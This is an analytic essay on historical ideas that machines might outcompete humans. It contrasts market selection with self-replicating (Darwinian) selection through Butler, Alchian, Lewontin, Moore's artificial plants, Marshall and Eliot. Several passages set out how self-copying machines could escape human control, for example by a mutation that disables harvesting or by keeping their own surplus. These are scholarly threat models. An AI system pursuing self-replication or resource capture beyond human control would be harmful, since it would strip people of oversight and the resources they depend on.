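# Market selection and Darwinian selection in visions of machines outcompeting humans

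## Two ways machines can be selected

The prediction that machines will outcompete humans is almost as old as the theory of evolution by natural selection. Within four years of Charles Darwin publishing *On the Origin of Species* in 1859, Samuel Butler wrote in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that humans "are ourselves creating our own successors". He expected the machines to eventually hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, cites that line as an early example in a long series of such predictions. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines, traces the idea through the rest of the century. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the economist Robin Hanson have since worked out versions in far more technical detail.

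Before anyone can assess a prediction of this kind, the word "outcompete" needs filling in. Compete at what, judged by whom? Tractors competed with horses at pulling ploughs, and farmers were the judges. Rats that reach an island compete with the native birds for food and nesting places, and there is no judge at all. Machines might beat people in the manner of the tractor, because those who pay for work prefer the work that machines do. Or they might beat people in the manner of the rats, by multiplying and taking over the land, energy and materials on which people depend. In the first case somebody can still stop buying. In the second there is no purchase to withhold. (It does not follow that the first case is harmless. Farmers were in charge of the switch to tractors throughout, and the number of working horses collapsed anyway.)

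Here, *selector* means whatever determines which machines continue and multiply and which disappear. Under *market selection*, machines, or the firms that make them, survive because buyers pay for what the machines do. Under *replicator selection*, machines survive because they copy themselves and acquire the resources to do so, whether or not anybody wants them. People usually mean replicator selection when they speak of Darwinian competition among machines. The exact difference between the two is hard to state because the standard definition of natural selection covers both.

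### Profit as the selector

Economists had a theory of market selection before anyone applied it to computers. In the 1940s they were arguing over whether businessmen set prices and employment by the calculations in textbooks. Richard Lester argued that they did not, and that the theory was therefore wrong. Fritz Machlup said they did. Armen Alchian, of the University of California at Los Angeles, thought both positions irrelevant, as he told a conference decades later (the remark is reprinted in Levallois (2008), *One Analogy Can Hide Another*). In his view, what a businessman believes he is doing does not settle whether his firm survives. Alchian stated the criterion for survival in his 1950 paper *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*: "those who realize positive profits are the survivors; those who suffer losses disappear."

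Selection depends on the profit a firm actually makes, whatever it intended. That profit only has to be positive, so a firm must do better than its existing rivals but need not come close to the best a firm could do. Alchian compared this to a race that the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing.

In his best-known illustration, nobody has any foresight. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might well call them shrewd. If someone then moves the petrol to another road, the travellers stranded there set off again, and the pattern of traffic changes although no driver has changed route.

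Another example in the same article bears more directly on machines replacing people. Suppose that wages rise, and every employer tells an interviewer that he has not adjusted his workforce. Firms that happened to use less labour per unit of capital now have lower costs, so they are more likely to survive, and eventually the average firm in the industry employs fewer people per unit of capital. On this account, machinery can displace labour across an industry without any employer deciding to replace workers.

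In practice, market selection works through money for growth. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, distinguish two channels. A firm that finances itself from retained earnings, the profits it has not paid out to its owners, uses them up when it makes losses and expands when it makes gains. A firm that relies on outside finance fails when investors will no longer supply it. Neither channel necessarily favours the most efficient firm. As some firms grow and others shrink, prices change, and the ranking of firms by profitability can change with them. Blume and Easley had shown earlier that inefficient firms can, for this reason, drive efficient ones out of a market. Survival in the market is therefore weaker evidence of efficiency than it may seem, for machines as well as firms.

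### Natural selection in the minimal sense

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary of it:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Differences in fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
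3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in fitness, so that a type that does well tends to have descendants that do well.

While all three hold, the population evolves. *Fitness* here means no more than the rate at which a type increases relative to its rivals.

Lewontin stressed how little these conditions require. They do not specify why one type does better than another or how traits are inherited, so inheritance can be genetic or cultural. They also do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster.

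One experiment in his review clearly shows the dependence on surroundings. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues set RNA molecules multiplying in a test tube. They chose what went into it, which was little more than the chemical building blocks and an enzyme to join them. Copying errors produced new variants, including one that resisted a chemical inhibitor of RNA synthesis. Without the inhibitor, both types doubled every minute, so neither gained on the other. When the researchers added the inhibitor, the ordinary type took 4.1 minutes to double and the resistant type took 2.0.

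Markets can meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. Firms differ in what they make and how they make it, and some earn more than others and expand. A firm mostly resembles itself a year earlier, and its rivals copy whatever seems to have worked. Alchian compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. He noted that imitation also produces novelty, because a firm that copies a rival imperfectly sometimes finds something better. Machines fit the scheme just as easily. Next year's tractor resembles this year's because engineers start from the existing drawings, so tractors have heredity even though they don't build other tractors.

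The fit is looser in places than this suggests. Alchian's travellers leave no descendants, so his example has variation and survival but no heredity, and "sorting" would be a better name for it than evolution. Survival can also be due to luck. Alchian borrowed a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off to toss coins and each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is level with the other player again. At one toss a second, eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A firm that has lasted for a century may likewise have survived by luck, in which case it has nothing useful to pass on to its imitators.

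The economist Edith Penrose objected to the use of biology in a social subject. According to Levallois, Alchian replied that his theory did not depend on the analogy, which he had added because readers of a draft urged him to. That seems right for the profit criterion. But where profits pay for expansion and rivals copy success, market selection, like replicator selection, meets the three conditions for natural selection in the minimal sense, so those conditions cannot distinguish the two. Philosophers now dispute whether competition among AI firms counts as natural selection in any stronger sense.

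### Breeders

In *Selection by Man*, a chapter of his 1868 book on variation under domestication, Darwin divided selection into three kinds, based on what the selector had in mind. In *methodical selection*, a person "systematically endeavours to modify a breed according to some predetermined standard". In *unconscious selection*, people keep the animals they value most and destroy the less valued, without any thought of altering the breed. The third kind is natural selection.

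*Breeder selection* is methodical selection applied to machines, in which a developer or owner deliberately chooses which designs to continue. Boudry and Friederich call this domestication, and describe AI systems as "going feral" if they come to reproduce without human supervision. A *feral* machine is one whose copying people no longer control.

Buyers' choices are closer to what Darwin called unconscious selection. Someone who picks the cheaper of two vacuum cleaners isn't trying to decide what vacuum cleaners will be like in thirty years, but many such choices together do much to determine it. Darwin held that unconscious selection worked slowly but produced great changes. He also thought it shaded into methodical selection, because someone who keeps a good animal will usually breed from it in the hope of getting more like it. Industry has the same gradation. A manufacturer who studies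 sales figures and designs the next model accordingly is like a methodical breeder guided by what buyers choose, and one who ignores the figures for long enough fails Alchian's criterion.

The comparison with animal breeding fails in one respect, because engineers produce variation on purpose and then choose among the results, which allows much larger steps. Darwin wrote that man "does not attempt to cause variability". A breeder waits for small differences to appear and then exploits them. Darwin was astonished at how small these differences could be. Celebrated breeders explained to him why they paired particular animals, but the animals all looked alike to him.

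These kinds of selection are easy to confuse, as the American botanist Asa Gray, one of Darwin's first defenders, did in his 1860 review of the *Origin*. In a passage quoted in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, Gray compared evolution to the history of boats, in which people add a new rig or a new rudder to an old boat. "If boats could engender", he wrote, the changes would pass to their offspring like those of domestic cattle, people would choose the best sorts for each use, and the intermediate forms would go out of use and become extinct. He concluded, "This is natural selection". Darwin's division would instead group the example with the breeding of domestic cattle, because people choose the boats even in the version where boats have offspring.

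### One equation for both

The arithmetic of selection is the same whoever does the choosing. Let sᵢ be the share of a population that belongs to type i, let gᵢ be the rate at which that type is growing, and let ḡ be the average growth rate of all the types, each weighted by its share. Then

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ (gᵢ − ḡ)

This is the *replicator equation*. A type gains share when it grows faster than the average and loses share when it grows more slowly. This follows because a share is a number divided by a total, so its proportional rate of change is the growth rate of the number minus the growth rate of the total. Despite its name, the equation has no term for self-copying, and it applies equally to bacteria and brands of soup.

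Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini (2019), in *Replicator dynamics in value chains*, use the equation for the market shares of firms and show where the growth rates might come from. All firms sell at the market price p. Firm i has unit cost Cᵢ and invests a fraction λ of its profit per unit in new capacity, which gives gᵢ = λ(p − Cᵢ). Putting this into the equation yields

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ λ (C̄ − Cᵢ)

where C̄ is the average unit cost, again weighted by share. The price has cancelled out. What remains is each firm's cost compared with the average, multiplied by λ, which sets the speed of the whole process. If the owners take all the profit for themselves, λ is zero and the shares stay where they are, however unequal the costs. (The model is tidier than the world, and Cantner and colleagues describe the evidence for it as mixed at best.)

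An invented example shows how little we can learn from the equation about what does the selecting. Suppose there are 100 machines of design A and 100 of design B. In the first case, factories build both designs to order, and there are enough orders for A to grow by 20% a year and B by 10%. In the second case, nobody orders B. Each B machine uses its output to build more B machines, and their number grows by 30% a year, while customers still order enough A machines for that design to grow by 5%.

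| Year | A, built to order | B, built to order | A's share | A, built to order | B, copying itself | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 5 | 249 | 161 | 61% | 128 | 371 | 74% |
| 10 | 619 | 259 | 70% | 163 | 1,379 | 89% |
| 20 | 3,834 | 673 | 85% | 265 | 19,005 | 99% |

After ten years, A makes up about 70% of the population in the first run, and B makes up about 89% in the second. An observer who saw only the head counts could not tell which run had customers, because one design outgrows the other in both. The growth rates are fixed here for simplicity. In a real market they would change with prices, as Blume and Easley's objection implies.

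In the first run, design B is outcompeted in the sense that its share falls from a half to less than a third, but the number of B machines still grows to more than two and a half times its starting level over ten years. A falling share becomes a falling number only when something such as land or energy runs short, so that one type can grow only at the other's expense. Predictions that machines will outcompete people could therefore mean that people end up with a small part of a very large economy, or that they end up with less than they have now. The replicator equation alone is compatible with either.

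Both kinds of selection can act on the same design. If a design owed part of its growth to orders and part to its own copying, gᵢ would be the sum of the two parts. The two kinds of selection can also oppose each other. Lewontin describes a case in the mould *Aspergillus*, where a mutant particle inherited outside the cell nucleus suppresses the normal particle inside each cell. Selection within cells favours the mutant, but a mould left with only the mutant dies, so selection among whole moulds limits its spread. Similarly, customers would limit the spread of a machine that copied itself in ways that harmed them, as long as they could cut it off.

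### Four questions

Since neither Lewontin's conditions nor the replicator equation separates the two selectors, the difference has to come from facts about the particular case. Four questions bring most of it out:

1. Who makes the copies?
2. Who chooses what to copy?
3. What does the choice reward?
4. Who keeps the surplus?

In the first run of the example, factories make the copies and buyers choose among the machines. In the second, the B machines copy themselves. No one chooses among them in any ordinary sense, but those that turn their output into copies faster leave more copies.

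The third question is harder than it seems, because the thing that earns the reward may be larger than the machine. Cantner and colleagues simulated an industry with three stages of production and three firms at each stage, linked in fixed supply chains. When the best firms at each stage belonged to the same chain, they won at every stage. When firms were matched without regard to quality, the chain with the lowest total cost still won, but some of its firms succeeded without being the best at their own stage, and average cost rose at one stage. By the same reasoning, a mediocre machine can spread because it is bundled with something excellent.

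*Surplus*, in the fourth question, means what a machine earns beyond its running cost. Suppose a machine costs $1,000 to build and earns a surplus of $200 a year. If its owner puts all of the surplus into new machines of the same type, their number grows by 20% a year. If the owner spends half of it on other things, their number grows by 10%. If the owner spends all of it on other things, their number does not grow, however good the machines are. Whoever controls the surplus therefore controls λ in the equation above.

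Blume and Easley report an analysis by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner of firms whose owners decide each year how much profit to withdraw. A firm run to maximize the expected value of these withdrawals keeps only a limited reserve, so a string of losses can bankrupt it. The policy that is best for the owners therefore does not give the firm its best chance of survival. Similarly, a machine that kept its earnings and spent them on copies of itself would outgrow an equally good machine whose owner took the earnings and spent them on other things.

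### Moore's artificial plants

With tractors, the first two questions hardly seem worth separating, since the manufacturer builds whatever customers order. They become distinct once a machine can build its own copies, as a proposal from the 1950s shows. The mathematician John von Neumann had already worked out the logic of a machine that assembles a duplicate of itself from parts in a stock room. Edward F. Moore, another mathematician, thought such a machine would be useless except as a demonstration. In *Artificial Living Plants* (*Scientific American*, 1956), he proposed one that would be economically useful.

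*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints the main passages. The first model would stand on a seashore and run on sunlight. It would take nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium and chlorine from the sea water, and silicon and perhaps iron from the beach. It would use these to make wires, gears, pipes and its other parts, and assemble them into another machine like itself. Later models could live in deserts or on the surface of the ocean. People would harvest the machines for their materials, such as magnesium from a machine built mainly of it, as they harvest cotton or mahogany.

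Moore conceded that an ordinary automatic factory would be simpler to design for making a given product. But a factory produces at a constant rate, while the number of plants would grow exponentially. If their number doubled every year, one plant would have more than a billion descendants after thirty years. *From Idea to Reality*, a later chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, describes the commercial side of the proposal. The plants had to double faster than money doubles at compound interest (about fourteen years at 5%), or an investor would do better to leave the money in the bank. Moore thought development might cost $50–70 million and take five to ten years if all went well, and hundreds of millions and several decades if it did not.

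The plants copy themselves, but people decide which design to release, where it may grow and how much of it to cut, and the surplus goes to whoever brings in the harvest. Farmers likewise select among cattle, which also reproduce by themselves. Self-copying alone is therefore not enough for replicator selection. People also need not select for yield. In a 1972 comment that Freitas and Merkle also reprint, Freeman Dyson thought that self-reproducing machines might play only a subdued part on Earth, because people might prefer to have corals and oysters collect the same minerals more quietly, even if less efficiently.

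Moore wrote that the plants "could not be allowed to reproduce indefinitely" because they would soon fill the oceans and the continents. He suggested giving them a tendency to migrate, like lemmings, to places where people could easily harvest them. He also advised against giving a plant any capacity to evolve, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics". In Lewontin's terms, he wanted heredity without variation, which would leave natural selection nothing to act on.

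A simple calculation shows why he was right to worry. Suppose that the plants double every year, and that people harvest enough of them to keep the population growing at only 5% a year. Suppose also that one plant in a million has a copying error that disables the migration, and that its descendants inherit the fault. Those plants never reach the harvest, so they keep doubling, and they outnumber all the others in the twenty-second year. They spread even though no buyer or breeder chose them and the harvester gets nothing from them. Moore's article discussed the ecological problems of his scheme in a single sentence.

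## Butler, Marshall and Eliot: machines bred by people and machines that copy themselves

Moore's plants could escape human control because they built their own offspring. Ninety-three years before Moore, Samuel Butler predicted that machines would come to dominate people even while people still built every one of them. His argument depends almost entirely on market selection. Two other Victorian writers, the economist Alfred Marshall and the novelist George Eliot, soon imagined machines that reproduced by themselves, with no customers involved.

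### Butler's letter of 1863

Butler had emigrated from England to New Zealand to farm sheep, and he read *On the Origin of Species* there soon after it came out. In December 1862 he published a dialogue about it in *The Press*, the Christchurch newspaper. One speaker describes how the settlers' cats had multiplied by eating quail. He explains that when the food ran short, famine would kill off the weaker and less cunning cats, and the breed would improve as a flock does when a farmer culls it carefully. Darwin saw the dialogue and sent it to a magazine editor, hoping it would be reprinted. In his covering note, printed in Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), he praised it as a clear and accurate view of his theory. So Butler understood the difference between selection by a breeder and natural selection when he wrote about machines six months later.

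In *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), signed "Cellarius", Butler proposed that somebody should sort machines into genera and species, as naturalists sort animals. That person would also show how "subservience to the use of man" had done for machines what natural selection had done for animals and plants. In this account people do the selecting, and a machine leaves descendants if they find it useful.

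Butler drew the same distinction in a footnote about his tobacco pipe. A small knob at the bottom of the bowl had once been broad and flat, so that a smoker could rest the pipe on a table without marking it, but had shrunk to a stub with disuse. Butler compared it to the rudimentary organs of animals, and thought such relics were rarer in machines because human selection works faster than natural selection. He also thought human selection was less reliable, writing that "Man may make mistakes; in the long run nature never does so."

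Butler's example of extinction works the same way. Watches descend from the cumbersome clocks of the thirteenth century, and if everybody switched to watches, clocks would die out like the early saurians. This would happen because people stopped wanting clocks, without watches having to act on clocks directly.

Butler then predicted that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". He expected the machines to treat them kindly, because machines would need people to feed them, repair them, bury their dead and deliver their young. He argued that if every animal in Great Britain except man died and all foreign trade stopped, the loss of human life would be fearful, and that machines would be at least as badly off if mankind disappeared.

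Butler contradicted himself about how long people would control the reproduction of machines. He wrote that the births of machines would "remain always in our hands", but a few sentences later he said they would do so only until machines acquired reproductive organs. He thought machines might acquire them because "man's interest lies in that direction". In other words, buyers would pay for an ability that could one day make buyers unnecessary. Reproductive organs would also weaken the reason he had just given for expecting machines to be kind to people. He did not pursue this, and instead called for every machine to be destroyed immediately. He added that if this proved impossible, human servitude had already begun.

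### How rivalry between people improves machines

That remark didn't explain why people who choose the machines can't also choose to stop. Butler answered nine years later in *Erewhon* (1872), a satirical novel whose narrator crosses a mountain range in a British colony and finds a country that destroyed its advanced machinery about five hundred years earlier. Chapters 23 to 25 contain the narrator's translation of "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the Erewhonians to do it.

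Its unnamed writer accepts that machines exist because they are useful to people, but he denies that this keeps people in charge, because "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He is answering an objection he expects from a calm reader, that machines will remain servants however clever they become because people scrap any machine that stops being useful.

For example, if two mill owners sell the same cloth and one buys a better loom, he can undercut the other, who must buy one too or lose his trade. Both must keep upgrading, because whoever adopts the next improvement first will gain the same advantage. Loom makers get orders only for their best designs, so competition between mill owners improves the looms from one generation to the next, even though the looms themselves don't compete.

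Butler compared this with progress among animals, which happens because the weaker die and the stronger breed. Machines cannot struggle with one another, so they "have got man to do their struggling for them". As long as a person encourages good machines and destroys bad ones, all goes well for him, or so he thinks. When he stops, he "is left behind in the race of competition", which will make him uncomfortable and may kill him. Butler's wording credits machines with cunning, but the mechanism works even if they want nothing, as in the case of the mill owners and their looms.

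No particular loom benefits, either. According to the treatise, machines bear people no malice for destroying a whole race of them, provided that people create a better one. In literal terms, machinery becomes more plentiful and improves, while individual machines and entire designs are expendable.

People select among machines by buying them, and competition selects among the buyers according to how well they choose. Alchian made part of this point in 1950, when he argued that profit determines which firms survive, whatever their owners intend. Butler had already suggested that firms survive partly by steadily improving their machinery. If so, a mill owner who hates machines either buys the new loom anyway or is replaced by someone who will.

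The argument also complicates the question of who keeps the surplus. The mill owner legally keeps it, but if he spends it all on himself while a rival spends half of his own on better looms, the rival may drive him out of business. The competition Butler describes therefore pushes up λ, the fraction of profit that firms put into new capacity.

One person who refuses a better machine changes very little, because his trade passes to people who accept it. This holds only where people compete for the same thing. A gardener who keeps his grandfather's spade loses nothing when a neighbour buys a new one. The argument also doesn't show that people acting together can't stop, since the Erewhonians did, after a long civil war that reportedly halved the population. The opponents of machinery won that war using every known improvement in weaponry and tactics, and they invented several new weapons. Butler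 made this a joke about the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion, who had insisted on it. It also follows from his theory that whoever neglects machinery loses, including people fighting to abolish it. The country's position behind unexplored mountains presumably helped the Erewhonians keep to their decision afterwards, because no rival with better machines could challenge them.

By 1872 the remedy had also become milder. The writer of the treatise calculates that if people lost all their machines at once, along with their knowledge of mechanics and all machine-made food, they would be extinct in six weeks. A few might survive longer, but within a year or two they would sink below the level of monkeys. He therefore recommends destroying only the machines people can possibly do without.

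### Bees, clover and thimbles

All of this would work even if machines could never reproduce. Butler still spent several pages on the objection that machines have no reproductive system, because the treatise is meant to show that a new form of life is coming.

Butler defines a reproductive system broadly, so that any machine that can systematically produce another machine has one. Nearly all machines are made with the help of other machines. He anticipates the objection that people make them do it, and answers that only the humble bee can fertilize red clover, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He counts the bee as part of that system, and says people may be part of the reproductive system of machines in the same way.

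The opponent then objects that machines do not produce their own kind, since a thimble is made by a machine and not by another thimble. Butler replies that a butterfly does not directly produce a butterfly either. It lays an egg, which becomes a caterpillar and then a chrysalis before there is another butterfly. Only a few ants and bees breed, and some machines might likewise do the breeding for the rest. He also thinks it misleading to treat a steam engine as a single thing. He calls it "a city or society", in which special machines make each part and assembling the parts is another department of the same system.

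As an account of heredity, this is sound enough, for thimbles as for tractors. As evidence that machines are escaping from human choice, it is weak. A bee visits the flowers that reward it, so clover that feeds bees well sets more seed. A bee is about as close to a customer as one finds in a meadow. Clover has spread by serving bees, as steam engines have spread by serving people. (Bees, however, cannot redesign the clover or agree to boycott it.)

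In the treatise, machines gaining reproductive organs of their own would be one more step in a series. Ploughs and spades used to "eat" through the stomach of the man or horse that worked them, whereas a steam engine burns its own fuel, and the writer calls this the main cause for alarm. The driver of a train has to hear another locomotive's whistle, but machines might one day do their own hearing. Each such step takes away a job that machines had needed people to do, and with it the chance to refuse to do that job.

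Reproduction alone would not finish the process, just as it did not for Moore's plants. The steam engines of *Erewhon* rely on colliers, coal merchants, railwaymen and stokers, whom the writer calls an army of servants, and somebody has to pay them. As long as a machine needs someone's consent to get fuel, its owner can stop it by cutting off the supply.

The four questions therefore have fairly clear answers for the machines Butler knew. People make the copies, using other machines as tools. Owners and buyers choose what to copy, and they reward whatever gives them an advantage over other people. The owners keep the surplus, although rivalry forces them to reinvest much of it in machinery. This is market selection. The passage about "subservience to the use of man" settles it for 1863, and the one about man doing the machines' struggling settles it for 1872. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*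 (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) comes close to this reading when it describes *Erewhon* as a story of humans and machines evolving together, driven by market economics. Replicator selection appears in Butler only as a possibility, in his remarks on reproductive organs.

### Limbs and parasites

Between the letter and the novel, Butler argued the opposite case in "Lucubratio Ebria" (roughly, "a drunken meditation"), which *The Press* published in July 1865, after he had returned to England. He called it a mistake to follow "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself, in treating machines as living creatures and expecting them to triumph over mankind.

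Butler now argued that machines are extra limbs. An early ape that carried a stick gradually became used to standing upright, and its mind grew along with its body. A man with an umbrella has acquired an organ that keeps off the rain, and a railway train is a "seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once". Natural selection preserved these new limbs, and human society absorbed them. On this account, machines are how the human organism advances, and they have no interests opposed to ours.

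In this version, the competition is between people who have many limbs and people who have few. Butler wrote that the principal varieties of mankind were now the rich and the poor. He considered a man who could attach part of a steamship to himself a more highly organized being than one who could not, and he proposed to measure the rich by the horsepower they could afford to set in motion. He admitted that some of this was open to question. If the limb view is right, "machines outcompeting humans" is a misleading description of people with machines outcompeting people without them.

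Butler describes much the same events in 1865 and 1872. People adopt machines that give them an advantage, and those who do not fall behind. His account of who benefits changed, however. In *Erewhon* the machines have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests", and *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes the relationship as parasitic. The treatise also raises the reverse possibility, that man might become a parasite on the machines, an "affectionate machine-tickling aphid".

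A parasite in the biological sense leaves its host worse off, and Butler offers little evidence that machines do this to people. The treatise concedes that "from a low materialistic point of view" the people who thrive best use machinery wherever they can do so at a profit, and a mill owner who grows rich on his looms is better off for it. The charge of parasitism still has some merit, because his advantage over his rivals vanishes as soon as they have the same looms, while his dependence on looms remains. Butler also feared that machines would "so equalise men's powers" that natural selection would stop weeding out weak bodies, until the human body became as rudimentary as the knob on his pipe. Here the limb argument counts against machines, since people whose umbrellas protect their lungs no longer need good lungs. This is speculation about a very long run, however, and it concerns people's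 bodies more than who controls the machines.

### How serious Butler was

Some reviewers read the machine chapters as an attempt to make Darwin look ridiculous, which worried Butler enough that he wrote to Darwin. In his letter of 11 May 1872, he called the idea that machines would supplant the human race "obviously absurd" and said that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He said he then put it in the novel to show how easily a writer with a little ingenuity can make an absurd proposition plausible, and that his target was "Butler's analogy". The letter's editors identify this as *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) by the theologian Joseph Butler, who argued that God was responsible for both the divine government described in the Bible and the order of nature because the two were alike. In the preface to the novel's second edition, Samuel Butler again denied laughing at Darwin and described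 the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He assured Darwin in a later letter that the new edition made clear he had "intended no villainy by the machines".

These disclaimers are not conclusive evidence. Butler revered Darwin and had good reason to make light of the chapters when writing to him. He had also returned to the material repeatedly over almost a decade, enlarging the 1863 letter for a London paper, the *Reasoner*, in 1865 and again for the novel. If he held any of these views in earnest, it was probably the limb view. "Lucubratio Ebria" opens with the pretence that its author has been drinking whisky, but Butler told the friend he sent it to that hardly a sentence was "written without deliberation" and that he had worked "upon tea, not upon whiskey". In a preface of 1901 he recalled that this view of machines had led him to the biological theory of his book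 *Life and Habit*, which he still believed to be "quite sound".

The novel distances Butler from the argument in several ways. The narrator is translating a treatise whose technical terms he does not know, and he skips the parts he cannot follow. The treatise's author comes from a nation whose scholars, according to the narrator, often argue for what they know to be untrue. *Babbage Meets Darwin* nonetheless treats the treatise as representative of Butler's own thinking because it grew out of his earlier articles. This reading is hard to reconcile with Butler's letter to Darwin, and the earlier articles also disagree with each other.

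If Butler meant the treatise's chapters to show how analogies mislead, the bees and the thimbles are the most likely examples. His intent matters less for the argument about rivalry, which does not rest on an analogy. A mill owner who neglects better looms loses business whether or not looms resemble animals.

### Marshall's Machine

Alfred Marshall, one of the founders of neoclassical economics, published his *Principles of Economics* in 1890. In the late 1860s he was a young mathematics graduate at Cambridge, more interested in the mind than in mathematics. He read a small discussion society, later known as the Grote Club, four papers on how far physical processes alone could explain mental life. The third, "Ye Machine" (about 1867), describes what we would now call a robot, with sensors and moving parts. *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes the relevant passages.

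The brain of Marshall's Machine is a mass of wheels. When two wheels turn together, the Machine links them with a loose band, and it tightens the band each time they do so again. Eventually the motion of one wheel is enough to turn the other, so the Machine comes to associate things that have occurred together. Marshall also described how it could learn from good and bad results.

He then supposed that the Machine "might make others like itself". These might differ slightly from their parent by accident. The ones best suited to their environment would "supply themselves most easily with fuel" and have the greatest chance of staying active for a long time. He concluded that the principle of natural selection "would thus be in full operation".

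Marshall wrote this passage before he became a founder of market economics, and it contains no prices or customers. The machines make the copies, and no one chooses among them. A machine keeps going by finding fuel, and each machine gets to use the fuel it finds. The lines about fuel establish that this is replicator selection.

Marshall's description falls slightly short of Lewontin's three conditions. It includes variation and heredity, but Marshall wrote of machines that last longer, whereas selection over generations requires machines that leave more descendants. Lasting longer leads to more descendants if a machine keeps reproducing. Suppose that every machine builds one copy at the end of each year for as long as it runs. Machines of one design find enough fuel to run for two years, and those of another find enough for three. If each design starts with a single new machine, the two-year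 design produces 89 new machines at the end of the tenth year and the three-year design produces 274. At the end of the twentieth year the figures are 10,946 and 121,415. But if every machine built only one copy in its life, at the end of its first year, both designs would produce one new machine a year for ever, so the longer life would make no difference to growth. Marshall seems to have assumed that a machine with fuel would go on reproducing.

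Marshall also went further than Butler on fuel. He thought a very powerful Machine might discover laws of nature that people had not yet found, and might "dig for its own coal in places where coal was never heard of". Such a machine would not depend on the colliers and coal merchants of *Erewhon*.

Marshall suggested that natural selection could help machines of this kind to cooperate and communicate, and could give them strong powers of sympathy and moral character. In the *Erewhon* treatise, the writer doubts that people could ever safely rely on a machine's conscience. Marshall's suggestion is reasonable for machines that need one another, since those that help each other find fuel may outlast those that do not. But it gives no reason to think that their sympathy would extend to people, who contribute nothing to the fuel supply in his example.

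"Ye Machine" was a thought experiment in psychology. Marshall used natural selection to explain how instincts could accumulate over generations, not to forecast the fate of mankind. Hardly anyone outside the club knew of the paper until the historian Tiziano Raffaelli published it in 1994.

### Eliot's unconscious race

George Eliot brought together the ideas of self-reproducing machines and the displacement of people. Her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), consists of essays by an imaginary scholar. In the penultimate essay, "Shadows of the Coming Race", the scholar discusses the future of machines with a friend, Trost, whose optimism he does not share. In the passages that *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes, the scholar foresees machines that have developed "conditions of self-supply, self-repair, and reproduction".

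In his letter of 1863, Butler expected machines to be kind to people because they would always need people to feed and repair them, deliver their young and bury their dead. Eliot's phrase describes machines that do all of this for themselves except the burials, so they lack this reason to be kind.

People lose their work first. The less skilled go before the rest, but in time even the ablest minds "subside like the flame of a candle in the sunlight". At this stage the process is still market selection, like the replacement of horses with tractors, because a worker loses a job to a machine only if an employer or a customer prefers what the machine does. The human body also degenerates, as in *Erewhon*, and people become "pale, pulpy, and cretinous" before they die out.

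Once the machines supply, repair and reproduce themselves, the answers to the four questions change. The machines make the copies, nobody needs to choose among them, their only reward is surviving and multiplying, and they keep the surplus. The phrase about self-supply is therefore the best evidence for replicator selection, and Taylor and Dorin also count evolution by natural selection among the chapter's themes. Marshall's version is more complete because it explains how the copies would come to differ, though it leaves out the part Eliot covers, in which people lose first their jobs and then their existence.

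Butler thought that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. She may have alluded to it on purpose, but she did not need it as a source for her ideas. *Babbage Meets Darwin* points out that she had read the *Origin* within days of its publication, that she knew Darwin and the philosopher Herbert Spencer, and that her partner, George Henry Lewes, had written about whether animals are machines. When someone asks her narrator where he got such ideas, he answers that they "seem to be flying around in the air with other germs".

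Eliot's chapter also considers consciousness, which plays no part in selection as Butler and Marshall describe it. The narrator and Trost disagree about whether consciousness is an advantage to a species or an "idle parasite" on it. If it is idle, machines lose nothing by being "free from the fussy accompaniment" of consciousness, and selection for self-supply would not produce it. The narrator ends by imagining a planet full of beings as blind and deaf as rock, which carry out changes as intricate as those of human language. There might be "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions", with nobody conscious even to enjoy the silence. As long as buyers do the selecting, a machine that no one enjoys or needs will die out, as Butler expected the clock to. Eliot's machines don't depend on buyers, so they could continue their orations for as long as they could find fuel and make repairs.

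## Miller and Drexler, 1988: programs competing in markets and in ecosystems

Marshall and Eliot imagined machines that evolve without customers, but they had nothing to experiment on. By the 1980s some programs could revise and copy software, so people had a practical reason to decide how the results should be selected. In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) asked which kind of competition would make such programs most useful. Mark Miller worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and Eric Drexler at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They hoped that evolution could produce programs more capable than anything people could design directly, and were not predicting the fate of mankind. They compared several evolving systems to decide which to imitate.

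Miller and Drexler use "ecosystem" for any set of things that evolve and interact under common rules, including markets. Their examples include a computer tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod and EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University that revised its own rules of thumb. The table summarizes their comparison.

| System | What multiplies | Source of variation | Measure of success | Rules | Behaviour that tends to win |
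|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's tournament | Strategies | People redesign them between rounds | Points | Repeated prisoner's dilemma | Nice and retaliatory |
| Living things | Genes | Mutation | Population, biomass, energy | Physics and genetics | "Teeth and armor" |
| EURISKO | Rules of thumb | Other rules of thumb | "Interestingness" | A few privileged rules | Self-rewarding |
| Ideas in general | Ideas, habits | Imagination, invention, confusion | Popularity | Human psychology | Useful or merely appealing |
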